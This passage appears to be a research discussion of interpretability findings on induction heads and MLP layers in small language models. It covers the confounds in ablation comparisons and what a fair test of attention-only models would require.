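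Ablating MLP layers in a trained model doesn't isolate their influence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared removing the strongest induction head with removing the whole MLP layer beside it in small open models. Removing the MLP layer often impaired the completion of repeated sequences at least as much. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. But an MLP layer is much larger than a head, and later layers were trained with its output present, so removing it could disrupt copying even if it plays no specific part in induction.

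Some of the heads' influence may also pass through MLP layers. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that silencing either induction heads or certain neurons in late layers of Llama 3.1 8B caused similar drops in performance on prompts that contained a pattern. It proposes that the heads detect the pattern and activate the neurons, though similar drops alone don't establish this. If the heads do activate the neurons, the two ablations interrupt the same process, and adding their effects would count it twice.

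The pair of small model series from 2022 is still the closest thing to a test of MLP layers alone, but adding MLP layers also added parameters, and the researchers did not measure few-shot learning. Ndubuaku and colleagues matched the number of parameters but not the depth, and did not measure how much either model relied on induction heads. Adding MLP layers to a model always changes its depth, width or size, so a fair test would need at least two comparisons, one at equal depth and one at equal size, with the same few-shot ablations in each.

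Such a test could also show whether function-vector heads need MLP layers. They might, because a head that carries the instruction "name the capital" is useful only if another part of the model can supply "Cairo". Ndubuaku and colleagues found that attention-only models fall behind mainly when they must rely on stored facts. Without MLP layers, a model might therefore gain less from encoding the task and depend more on copying.
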